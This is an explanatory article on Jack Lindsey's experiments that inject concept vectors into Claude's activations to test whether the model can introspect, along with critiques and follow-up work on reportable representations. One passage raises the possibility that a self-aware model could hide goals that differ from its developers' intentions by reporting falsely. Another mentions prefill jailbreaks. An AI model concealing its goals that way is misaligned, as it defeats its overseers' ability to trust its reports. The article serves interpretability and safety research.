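# "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models": Jack Lindsey's 2025 experiments on Claude

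## What does the paper mean by introspection, and how does it test for it?

Introspection is the ability to observe and reason about one's own thoughts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* examines whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, have any such ability. Its sole author is Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He leads its "model psych team", as he called it in the Niskanen Center interview *AI psychology with Jack Lindsey*. Anthropic published the paper in late October 2025 on Transformer Circuits, its site for research into the inner workings of models, and Lindsey posted a version to the preprint server arXiv in January 2026.

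Lindsey placed a known pattern in a model's internal computations, asked the model about its own state, and checked whether the answer matched the pattern. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in the main experiment, detecting and correctly naming the pattern in about 20% of trials under the most favourable settings. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

### Why asking the model is not enough

Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of which describes what goes on in people's heads. A model can therefore write a fluent account of its own thinking whether or not the account matches anything happening inside it. For example, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to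 revision, and under revision it claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no way of doing.

This is called confabulation, which means giving a plausible account of one's own states that is not based on them. The falsehood is easy to spot here, but Gemini's claim to have started by thinking about the key characteristics of elephants is harder to judge, because some activity in the network might loosely correspond to it. Further questions do not help much, because the model can draw on the same training to answer them. But Comșa and Shanahan, and also Lindsey, point out that a model's ability to imitate introspection does not show that it lacks real introspection.

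Earlier researchers had mostly worked around the problem by asking models for facts about themselves that an experimenter could check from outside. They tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, recognise text they wrote, or describe a habit that training gave them. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) set off the main dispute. It trained one model to answer questions about its own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character of its output would be, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. For example, Llama 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting itself than GPT-4o was at predicting it, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have "privileged access" to facts about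 themselves, meaning access that an outside observer lacks.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, disputed the inference, arguing that a model may predict itself best simply because it resembles itself more than any other model does. They tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on grammar and word prediction. For each pair of models, they measured how well one model's answers to questions about language matched the probabilities the other assigned to the same sentences or words. Similarity between the models explained how well they matched, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than that similarity would predict.

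Lindsey thinks models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling others because they have privileged access to their own learned abstractions. But he thinks none of these results shows that a model is aware of what it is computing at the time. He prefers to call the ability "self-modeling" and keeps "introspection" for access to internal states, which had not been examined in most of the earlier studies.

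### How to give a model a known thought

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a sequence of processing steps called layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Each layer reads the running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Someone with access to the model's parameters can pause the computation at any layer to read and change the residual stream.

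Researchers had already found that certain directions in this space of numbers stand for concepts, in the sense that pushing the residual stream along one makes the output more likely to reflect that concept. They call this pushing activation steering. Lindsey's concept injection applies it to questions about the model's own state.

Take the concept of bread. Lindsey gives the model a transcript in which a user writes "Tell me about bread", and he records the activations at the last token before the reply starts. Much of what he records has little to do with bread. It reflects the fact that someone has made a request, that the request is for information, and that a reply is due. To strip out this common part, he records the activations at the same point for 100 other words, including desks, gondolas and laughter, and subtracts their average:

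*v* = *h*(bread) − average of *h*(word) over the 100 baseline words

Here *h* is the recorded activation vector and *v* is the concept vector for bread. To inject the concept, Lindsey runs the model on some quite different prompt and adds a multiple of *v* to the residual stream at one layer, the same layer he took it from:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The multiplier *α* is the injection strength. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and in some experiments 16. For example, suppose each vector had three numbers instead of the thousands in a real model. If *h*(bread) is (3, 1, 5) and the baseline average is (2, 1, 1), then *v* is (1, 0, 4). If the residual stream on the new prompt is (0, 2, 1), injection at strength 2 changes it to (2, 2, 9). The later layers process the altered vector the same way they would have processed the original.

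Lindsey made vectors this way for 50 words, including dust, secrecy, algorithms and bread. For some of his illustrations, he used a simpler contrast between two prompts. For example, he made an "all caps" vector by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters.

In an ordinary conversation, nobody can check a model's description of itself, because nobody has an independent record of what the model was representing at the time. When the experimenter injects a concept vector, he knows at least one thing about the model's state, and the text of the prompt gives no hint of which concept he chose. He can also run the same prompt with and without the injection. If the model reports a thought about bread only when the bread vector is present, the vector caused the report.

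Lindsey warns, though, that a concept vector may carry meanings for the model besides the intended one, so the experimenter doesn't know exactly what was injected. He takes the bread vector from a moment when the model is about to talk about bread, so it could well contain something like a plan to say the word. The setting is also unnatural, since models never encounter injected vectors in training, and it is unclear how far the results carry over to normal use.

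### The four criteria

Lindsey credits a model with introspective awareness when it describes something about its own internal state and the description meets four criteria. He allows that a system might introspect without reporting it. He also treats introspective awareness as a matter of degree, since a model could have it for only some of its states and in only some contexts.

The description must be *accurate*. Models often fail this requirement. They sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have, and they can misdescribe how they do calculations.

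A model can describe itself accurately without introspecting, however. It may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the standard design for such models) only because its developers trained it to give that answer. So the description must also have *grounding*, meaning that it must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. Injection tests this criterion most directly, since it changes the state and leaves the prompt alone.

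*Internality* requires that the state's causal influence on the model's report not run through the model's own output. Lindsey gives two examples that fail this requirement. In one, a model works out that a user has jailbroken it (tricked it into ignoring its safety training) from the odd things it said in earlier turns. In the other, researchers steer a model to obsess over a concept, and it recognises the obsession after writing a few sentences. Both reports could be accurate and could depend on the state they describe, but the model based them on its own transcript, which anyone else could have read too.

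This criterion makes Lindsey's definition stricter than Comșa and Shanahan's, which counts a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. They count it as minimal introspection when Gemini correctly estimates its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, from the style of its recent answers. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that an outside reader could make the same estimate, and in their experiments models guessed their own temperature no better than that of other models. They require a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the human example of hunger, which people can recognize without watching what they do. Lindsey finds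 the stricter definition more compelling. In his main experiment, he counts a success only if the model reports an injected thought before writing the injected word, because the word would be a clue in its own output.

The last criterion, *metacognitive representation*, is the hardest to test. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it in a way that pushes it to say "love". The model answers "I am thinking about love." This answer is accurate, and it depends on the stimulation, which acted from inside the model. But the model may have begun with "I am thinking about" because of the question and then produced "love" because of the stimulation, without registering the thought before it finished the sentence. Lindsey therefore requires that the report derive from an internal representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about love" rather than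 just "love".

Lindsey acknowledges that he does not demonstrate such representations directly. He tests for them indirectly by asking whether the model detects an injected thought, so that the answer he is looking for is "yes" rather than "love" or "bread". A push towards the word "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes". If the model says yes when there is an injection and no when there is none, some further step must have turned the presence of the unusual pattern into an answer about it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of open-weight models, also distinguishes detection (saying that something is there) from identification (naming it). Identification can be a mere readout, since a model with a bread vector in a late layer can simply output "bread", but detection requires the model to compare its internal state with the rest of the context.

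The indirect test is limited because, as Lindsey notes, the internal recognition behind a "yes" might capture only one property of the thought, such as that it was out of place. Such a signal contains much less information than a representation of "a thought about bread", and later critics have argued over whether it counts as introspection.

### The models

Lindsey tested nine production models, meaning versions Anthropic had released to the public. From newest to oldest, they are Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 3.5 (the revised version), Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 3 and Haiku 3. He ran the experiments before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. The newer models are generally more capable, with the main exception that Opus 3 outperforms the 3.5 models in some areas.

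Lindsey also tested two other groups of models to help explain differences among the nine production models. Every production model starts as a base model, trained only to predict text, and becomes an assistant through post-training. Post-training also shapes how the assistant talks about itself, and some older Claude models are reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. A low score from one of these models could reflect that reluctance more than a lack of ability. Lindsey therefore included unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which were built from the same base models but given different post-training, meant to minimise refusals and with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. He also ran the main experiment on some base models to see how much of the ability exists before post-training.

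The comparisons between Claude models are still rough. The models differ in many ways at once, and Lindsey grants that this makes it hard to tell why one does better than another.

### What hangs on the answer

If models could report reliably on their own states, people could ask them why they made a decision, how sure they are, or where their reasoning is flawed, and get an answer based on what happened inside the model. Binder and colleagues had also suggested that people might learn something by asking a model whether it is suffering.

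Lindsey sees a danger in the same ability. A model with real access to its own states might be better at recognising that its goals differ from those its developers intended, and it could learn to hide the difference by reporting selectively or falsely. He suggests that interpretability researchers might then spend less effort on working out the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour and more on building "lie detectors" to check what models say about those mechanisms.

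Lindsey claims very little about consciousness. Some theories hold that conscious experience requires metacognitive representations, which he tests only indirectly. Other theories give biology an important role and might treat introspective mechanisms as irrelevant. Lindsey writes that his results could arguably count as evidence of "access consciousness", the availability of information to a system for reasoning and report. The results do not bear on subjective experience, and he advises against drawing strong conclusions from them about whether AI systems are conscious.

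## Can Claude notice and name a concept placed in its activations?

In Lindsey's first experiment, the user tells the model that they are an interpretability researcher who can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into its mind. The user says they will inject a thought about a specific word on half the trials and nothing on the rest. Lindsey prefills the model's reply with "Ok". The user then announces the first trial and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

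Injection starts at the line break just before the words "Trial 1" and continues through every token of the reply. The concept vector is therefore added while the model processes the question and its own answer, but not while it reads the explanation. For each combination of model, layer and injection strength, Lindsey ran 50 trials with vectors drawn at random from his set of 50. He used strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and layers spaced roughly evenly through the model, and collected 100 tokens of each reply.

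Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the reply met four conditions:

- The model says it notices an injected thought.
- It correctly identifies the concept.
- It reports noticing the thought before it mentions the word.
- The reply is coherent, without garbled text or hallucinations.

The rule about order serves Lindsey's internality criterion, but the judge's instructions were a little looser than the rule. They allowed the model to report the thought "prior to, or along with" the word, and they accepted "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the word as a reply. In that reply, the model doesn't separately report detecting a thought. The reply is close to "I am thinking about love", which Lindsey's fourth criterion excludes. He does not say how many successes took this form. In the successful replies he quotes for dust, constellations, secrecy, poetry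 and algorithms, the model says it notices something before it names the word.

### A successful trial

When Lindsey injected the dust vector at strength 2, Claude Opus 4.1 began with "I notice something unusual". It then described a sense of dust that felt "artificially prominent in my processing", mentioned dryness and fine granular matter, and concluded that it had detected an injected thought about dust. With no injection, the model answered that it detected nothing.

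The experiment can confirm the parts of this reply that say there was an injection and that it was about dust. There is no record of whether dust felt artificial or stood out from the conversation, and the model could have taken that language from the prompt, which had just told it about thoughts placed in its mind from outside. Lindsey gives the same warning about his "all caps" example, in which Opus 4.1 correctly connected the injection with loudness or shouting but also called it "overly intense". When he injected vectors for shutdown and appreciation, the model claimed to have emotional reactions, but the experiment was not designed to test such claims.

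### How far the numbers go

Opus 4 and 4.1 succeed on about 20% of trials at their best settings. For Opus 4.1, the best layer is about two thirds of the way through the model, and injection strengths 2 and 4 work about equally well. Lindsey reports that the production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials, in which he injected none.

These samples are small. A rate of 20% on 50 trials is 10 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, since a model with that rate would still produce none in 100 trials about one time in twenty.

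The 20% is also the best result from a sweep over many settings, and picking the best result favours lucky settings. If ten settings each had a true success rate of 15% and were tested with 50 trials, the highest observed rate would average about 23%. The distortion is probably smaller for Opus 4.1, because its success rate peaks sharply at one layer and few other settings come close. The sweep makes the size of the effect uncertain, but chance is still a poor explanation for its existence. If the true rate were 3% at every setting, a given setting would reach 10 successes in 50 trials about twice in a million attempts, so a search through even 100 settings would almost never produce that result.

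A "yes" from the model is much stronger evidence than a "no". Suppose an experimenter injects a thought on half the trials, as stated in the prompt, and the model answers "yes" on 20% of those trials and 3% of the others. A "yes" is then right about 87% of the time. After a "no", the chance of an injection falls only from 50% to about 45%.

### How it fails

Most trials fail, and they fail in several ways. At low strengths, the model usually reports no injected thought. Lindsey suggests that these injections may be too weak to notice, but the model also misses some concepts at strengths where it detects others.

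Sometimes the model denies detecting anything, yet the concept appears in its answer. With the ocean vector, it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey counts this as a failure, though he allows that another mechanism, such as an impulse to refuse, might be masking some introspective process. The later study *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports that possibility, since detection improved when the researchers removed the directions in activation space associated with refusal.

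When a concept is injected at high strength, it dominates the model's response, an effect Lindsey calls "brain damage". Injecting "dust" led the model to describe a faint speck of dust as if it could see it. Injecting "vegetables" made it lose track of what it was and write "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Even stronger injections often produce garbled text.

When a concept is injected in later layers, the model can detect it only after it has written the word. In one trial with the amphitheaters vector, Opus 4.1 first denied detecting a thought. It then began to describe its mental state as feeling like "my typical amphitheaters", broke off with "wait, that's odd" and changed its answer to yes. The final answer is correct, but the model may have inferred it from the out-of-place word in its own output.

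Some of the helpful-only models gave false positives, claiming to detect a concept when none had been injected. In these cases, the helpful-only version of Opus 4 most often named "apple" or "elephant", but also umbrellas, carousels and the colour blue.

### Does injection just make the model say yes?

A concept vector might push the model towards "yes" in general, or make it less confident in its usual "no". To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Half were factual, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. Injection did not increase the number of yes answers. At high strengths, but not at strength 2, the model became incoherent and gave neither answer.

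This makes a strong general bias unlikely. A weaker bias is harder to rule out, because the model has much stronger evidence that humans cannot breathe underwater than that nobody has injected a thought. A bias too weak to change its answer about breathing underwater could still change its answer about injected thoughts.

Whether Opus 4.1 notices an injected vector depends on the vector's direction as well as its size. To test whether size alone was enough, Lindsey injected random vectors, which stand for no particular concept. Opus 4.1 noticed none of them until he made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength that was enough for real concepts. Even then it noticed only 9 out of 100.

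Lindsey also injected concept vectors in reverse, subtracting them instead of adding them. At strength 4, the model noticed these about as often as ordinary concept vectors, even though a reversed concept such as "minus bread" has no obvious meaning. On trials with random or reversed vectors, it claimed to find words such as "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness", with no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made these words up, but thinks it may still have detected that something was there.

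### Does it say yes so that it can talk about the concept?

After publication, Morris and Plunkett (2025) raised a subtler objection in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. An intervention can make a self-report accurate without the report depending on the state it describes. For example, a model trained to take risks might then call itself risk-seeking, but the training could have produced the behaviour and the description separately, without the model examining itself. Morris and Plunkett at first considered Lindsey's experiment the only one they knew of that effectively ruled this out. They saw no way for an "all caps" vector to produce a report of injection directly, because the vector has nothing to do with the idea of being injected.

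Derek Shiller, a philosopher, disagreed in the comments. He asked readers to imagine a playwright who has bet $1,000 that he can work the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. In the next scene, a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright can win by having the patient first say "yes" and then report seeing an aardvark, even though nobody has introspected. Similarly, an ocean vector might incline the model to mention the ocean soon, and claiming to detect a thought would be a convenient way to do so. As Shiller noted, language models can plan ahead in this way, and Lindsey's own earlier work had shown it. Lindsey's method of making the vectors somewhat strengthens the objection, since they may already contain something like a plan to say the word.

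Lindsey responded with a new version of the prompt, instructing the model to "tell me about a concept of your choice" if it detected no thought. The model could then talk about the injected concept whether it answered yes or no. If it had been answering yes because that let it mention the concept, many of the yes answers should have disappeared. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, and its replies resembled the earlier ones. Lindsey added the result in a revision of the paper, where he credits Shiller with inspiring a new control experiment.

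The new request also resembles "Tell me about bread", the kind of request from which Lindsey took the vectors, so a model merely inclined to talk about the concept should have been able to do so at least as easily through the "no" route. But 9 successes in 50 could reflect a true rate from about 10% to 31%, so the inclination might still account for some of the original successes. Shiller called the follow-up decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation but still wanted more experiments. Another commenter under Morris and Plunkett's post suggested a harder test, in which the experimenter tells the model that he sometimes injects thoughts about one concept, then injects a different one. A mere inclination to mention the injected concept would then be less likely to produce a "yes".

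### Does the model need to be told about injection?

The standard prompt describes the whole procedure, which may help the model notice an injection or may just lead it to claim one. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the procedure. The model said yes in 42% of 50 trials with a concept injected at the best layer and strength 2, compared with 20% of the time without injection.

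The 42% is not a success rate, because the model often says yes to this question when nothing has been injected, and a "yes" does not show that it has recognised the concept. Lindsey found that only 2 of 50 replies (4%) suggested introspective awareness, compared with about 20% with the full explanation. In one of the two, the model described grand concert halls or amphitheaters after he injected "amphitheaters", and in the other it said that something was happening with memory after he injected "memories".

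The model may have detected something unusual without being able to identify it, which could explain the rise from 20% to 42%. Or the injection may have made it more willing to answer yes to a vague question about itself, which the 20 unrelated questions would not necessarily reveal. Lindsey concludes that the explanation in the standard prompt makes detection easier and that the ability may be present to a lesser degree without it.

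Lindsey also asked the models what they were thinking about and what was going on in their minds. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept significantly more often than the other models. These questions are weaker tests of introspection, because a model can pass them just by having an impulse to say the word.

### Which concepts and which models?

Opus 4.1 notices some kinds of concept better than others. Lindsey made 50 vectors for each of five categories: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. The model did best on abstract nouns such as justice, betrayal and tradition, but had some successes in every category. Lindsey also had the impression that it was good at noticing abstract concepts with some emotional charge.

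Lindsey does not explain the difference, which may partly come from the size of the injected vectors. Each vector is the concept's activations minus the baseline average, multiplied by the injection strength, so a concept further from that average gets a larger injection at the same strength. The 100 baseline words are mostly physical things such as desks, gondolas and bacon, with only a few abstractions such as justice and patience. If abstract nouns differ more from the average, an injection at strength 2 is larger for them than for hats or keys.

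To compare models, Lindsey took each one's best layer and injection strength and subtracted its false positive rate from its success rate. The subtraction is needed because injection tends to make a model mention the right word whether or not it has noticed anything. If a model said yes on 40% of trials both with and without an injection, and always named the concept when there was one, its success rate would be 40%, twice that of Opus 4.1. But its net score would be zero, because its yes answers wouldn't depend on whether Lindsey had injected anything.

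Opus 4 and 4.1, the two strongest models, had the highest net scores. Among the other models, the more capable ones did not reliably do better, so the top two scores are weak evidence that the ability grows with general capability. Sampling error and the benefit from the sweep also affect each model's score differently, and small differences between the weaker models could easily be noise.

The helpful-only variants show how much the result depends on training. Some frequently claimed to detect thoughts that were not there. But the variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 reported detecting a thought and named the right concept significantly more often than they gave false alarms. For some older models, the helpful-only variants did better than the production versions, which suggests that reluctance had lowered the production models' scores.

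The base models had fairly high false positive rates, and none had a net score above zero. Lindsey takes this to mean that post-training is key to eliciting the ability. He leaves open whether the differences among the finished assistants come from their base models, their post-training or both.

### An anomaly detector?

Lindsey is more puzzled by how the model notices the injection than by how it names the concept afterwards. He suggests that the model computes whether its activations fit the rest of the context.

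Lindsey guesses that the model has an anomaly detector, a mechanism that becomes active when activations depart from the values expected in a given context. Such a detector could work without identifying what the unusual pattern meant, which fits the trials where Opus 4.1 noticed a reversed vector and then apparently invented a word for it. Because the model notices some concepts more easily than others and has much more trouble with random vectors, Lindsey suggests that the detector may respond only to departures in certain directions.

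A single layer could easily implement a simple version by comparing the activations with one fixed baseline, using a separate neuron (a small computing unit) for each direction in which they might depart from it. But what counts as normal depends on the prompt. A strong representation of bread is expected in a conversation about baking but out of place in one about neural networks, so the real mechanism would have to adjust its baseline to the text.

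Lindsey did not search for this mechanism inside the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* later did in open-weight models, and also describes what it found as a form of anomaly detection. Claude never encountered an injected vector in training, so if it has such a detector, training must have produced it for some other purpose, which Lindsey does not identify.

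## Can Claude separate thoughts from text, recognise its own words and control what it represents?

Because Lindsey's concept vectors come from the model's responses to text, an injection might just make the model hallucinate text. A model reporting a thought about bread would then in effect have misread its prompt. This worry motivates his remaining experiments, which test whether a model can distinguish an injected concept from the text in its prompt, distinguish what it meant to say from what someone else wrote for it, and change its own representations on request.

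### Thoughts and text

Lindsey shows the model a sentence and injects the vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", at the sentence's tokens. In one run, he asks the model what word it thinks about when it reads the sentence and tells it to answer immediately. In a separate run with the same injection, he asks it to copy the sentence. If the injection worked like extra text, it should cause errors in the copy.

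Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words. A copy counted as correct only if it matched the sentence exactly. To score Claude's answer about the thought, he showed it to a judge model with ten words, the injected word and nine random ones, and asked which was most closely related to the answer. Guessing would score 10%.

Opus 4.1 could do both tasks at intermediate injection strengths within a certain range of layers. It did best about two thirds of the way through the model, at the same layer as in the injected-thoughts experiment. Lindsey compared the models by how often each got both answers right for the same pair, using each model's best layer and strength. All of them scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 scored highest.

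Hallucinated text is therefore a poor explanation, but the copying task may be easier than it looks. An injection two thirds of the way through the model changes only that layer and later ones. The earlier layers still hold the original sentence, so the model could copy it from there without separating it from the injected concept.

Lindsey's own explanation is similar and relies on attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens. The model might use heads in early layers when asked to copy text and heads in later layers when asked about its thoughts. Or it might store the text and the thought in the same layers but along different directions, with different heads reading each.

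In either case, the model has to match the request to the right heads. Lindsey finds this interesting but not very sophisticated, since models select mechanisms this way for many tasks. He suggests that models may have learned this skill from predicting what characters in a text will do and say, which is easier for a model that tracks the characters' thoughts.

The experiment is weaker evidence of introspective awareness than the injected-thoughts experiment, because the model only has to name a concept, not detect that anything unusual is present. However, Lindsey injects the concept over the sentence and not over the answer, so the model has to retrieve it from earlier tokens. It does this when he asks about its thoughts, and the concept does not intrude when he asks it to copy the sentence.

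The result also depends on the prompt's wording. Lindsey noticed informally that the Opus models did much worse when he removed "Answer immediately". He calls the result an existence proof, meaning it shows that the ability exists but not how general it is.

### Words the model did not choose

Users can prefill Claude's side of a conversation with words it didn't generate. This is a common way to jailbreak a model, so developers train models to resist it, and Claude has become fairly good at detecting text that is out of character. Lindsey wanted to know whether it does this by introspection.

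Lindsey again shows the model a sentence and asks what word comes to mind, but this time he prefills the answer with a random word, such as "bread". He then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and judging whether "bread" was a likely reply. Anyone with the transcript could do the same, so this would not meet the internality criterion. The model could instead check what it had been about to say, which its activations from before the prefill may still record. Lindsey notes that it could also use a method between these two.

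To find out, he injects the bread vector over the sentence before the prefilled word. The transcript stays the same, but Opus 4.1 now sometimes says that it meant to say "bread" and invents a reason why the word came to mind. The reason in the bread example is so bizarre that the model backs away from it, but in another example the model confidently asserts a more plausible one.

Lindsey measures the effect by the apology rate, which is how often the model says the word was an accident. If the model claims the word and then backs away, he does not count it as an apology. He compared three conditions on 50 pairs of sentences and prefilled words:

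- He injects nothing.
- He injects the vector for the prefilled word.
- He injects the vector for a different, random word.

Injecting the random word tests whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Injecting the matching word significantly lowered the apology rate within a range of layers. To compare models, Lindsey measured the drop from whichever of the other two conditions had the lower apology rate, so a general disturbance could not inflate the result. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many other models showed smaller ones.

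The matching concept also has to be active before the word appears. When Lindsey injected it after the prefill, during the question about whether the model had meant the word, the apology rate did not fall in the same way. So having "bread" active when the model answers the question is not enough to make it claim the word.

The best layer for Opus 4.1 was just past halfway. The layer two thirds of the way through, which worked best in the previous experiments, had no effect here. Lindsey infers that the model uses different mechanisms to report a thought and to check whether a thought matches what it said.

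Lindsey suggests that "concordance heads" might check whether the model intended a word. An attention head determines how much weight to give each earlier token by comparing a query from the current token with keys from earlier ones. Here the query could represent the word that appeared in the answer, and the key could represent the word the model had intended. A close match would indicate that the model meant to say the word. This mechanism would be useful in ordinary text prediction, where it helps to track how predictable the text has been so far. It would also help an assistant detect prefills.

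The advantage of this experiment over the others is that it tests something the model might do in normal use, with a prompt that doesn't mention injected thoughts. But it is hard to be sure that the injected vector acts as an intention to say the word. Lindsey injects it over the sentence, where it might instead change what the model takes the sentence to be about. "Bread" would have been a reasonable answer if the sentence had been about a bakery, so a model that reread the sentence that way might accept the word without checking any earlier intention.

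The control with the later injection does not rule this out, because it also leaves the model's understanding of the sentence unchanged. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy the sentence, but a model can copy a sentence and still misidentify its topic. A cleaner test would be to inject the concept only at the last token before the answer, where the model selects its answer.

### Thinking about aquariums

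In the last experiment, Lindsey asks the model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as aquariums. In the comparison condition, he tells it not to think about aquariums. He injects nothing in either condition, and checks how strongly the model represents the word while it writes the sentence.

He measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the earlier example with three numbers, the bread vector was (1, 0, 4), and the injection changed the residual stream from (0, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 9), which raised its cosine similarity with the bread vector from 0.43 to 0.98. In the real experiment, Lindsey compares the activations at each token of the sentence with the aquariums vector, and uses the vectors for other unrelated words as a baseline.

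Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it above the baseline when told not to. The representation was often strong at a few tokens and weak at others, with no obvious pattern. The gap between the two instructions was usually larger in older and less capable models, so this is the one experiment in which Opus 4 and 4.1 do not stand out.

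The newer models differ in their final layers. In Opus 4.1, the representation of the word falls back to the baseline by the final layer, where the model settles on its next word, while in the Claude 3 models it stays above the baseline. Lindsey suggests that the older models have something like an impulse to say the word, while Opus 4.1 represents it silently. But a simpler explanation, he says, is that a more capable model may be more confident about the next word of the sentence, and this outweighs everything else in the last layers.

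Promising a reward had almost the same effect as an instruction. The model represented aquariums more strongly when the prompt offered a reward for thinking about them than when the incentive was negative.

Lindsey tested whether any positive or negative phrase about aquariums would produce such a gap, using prompts such as "There is no such thing as aquariums" and the same sentence without the "no". Another version promised the model a reward or a punishment if the *user* thought about aquariums. These prompts produced much smaller gaps or none, so the effect seems to depend on telling the model what to do, or giving it a reason to do it.

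Lindsey thinks the mechanism could be simple. Some attention heads probably copy information from earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, which would leave a trace of "aquariums" in the model's activations as it writes the sentence, whatever the instruction says. An instruction to think about the word might also mark it as worth attending to, which would strengthen the trace. Models need something like this to follow ordinary requests to talk about a topic, and they may use the same mechanism when asked to think about one.

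None of this requires introspection. The model doesn't report anything about its own state, and it doesn't need to monitor whether it is succeeding. Any instruction changes a model's activations, and this one changes them in the direction Lindsey measures. He acknowledges that the experiment may not require introspective awareness as he defines it, and includes it to give a fuller picture of what models can do with their internal states. The representation could also be a by-product of preparing to write about aquariums, although he tried to make this less likely by telling the model to write only the sentence.

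### Which representations can Claude report?

Lindsey's team at Anthropic returned to these questions in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The team looked for what distinguishes the representations a model can report from those it cannot. They worked mainly with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations slightly in this direction makes the model more likely to output the token, immediately or later. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts to find what the model is ready to output in general, not just in one context. Only a few dozen of these directions are noticeably active at any moment. The J-space is the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can describe.

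In one test, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model said "Rugby".

Next they made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They scaled the two parts to the same size and repeated the swap with each. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. That 5% disappeared when they prevented the outside part from affecting the J-space in later layers.

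The researchers chose the J-space directions for their effect on the model's output, so some connection between the J-space and the model's reports was inevitable. It was less predictable that the other 93% of a concept vector would contribute almost nothing to those reports.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern with a version of the injected-thoughts prompt. The inside part of the vector often led the model to name the concept, while the outside part rarely did, even at much higher strengths. However, they prefilled the model's claim to have detected a thought, so it only had to name the thought. The result therefore helps explain how the model identifies an injected thought but provides little evidence about detection.

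They also found some evidence that attention heads fetch thoughts from earlier tokens. They picked out the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that were best at carrying J-space content from one token to another. When they switched off these heads, the model named the injected concept in 9% of trials, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate.

Claude also uses information that is not in the J-space. For example, when it continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it must track the number of characters in each line. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no numbers in the J-space during this task, and changing the J-space numbers did not change where the model broke the line. But when they asked how long the line was, numbers appeared there, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. Claude's ability to report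 something therefore depends partly on whether a question has brought it into the J-space.

### Which representations can it change?

Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the thought-control experiment with the J-lens. They told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and the J-lens showed "orange" along with words such as "thinking" and "imagery". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, "nine" appeared in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. So the model can carry out a short calculation that never appears in its output, as well as keep a word active.

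Claude's control over what it represents is imperfect. When the model was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when the prompt did not mention it. The researchers compare this to people thinking of a white bear when told not to. They also found that merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. Some of the apparent control may therefore just be a response to seeing the word, although that would not explain why "think about" has a stronger effect than "ignore". According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, Claude has trouble changing representations outside the J-space on request.

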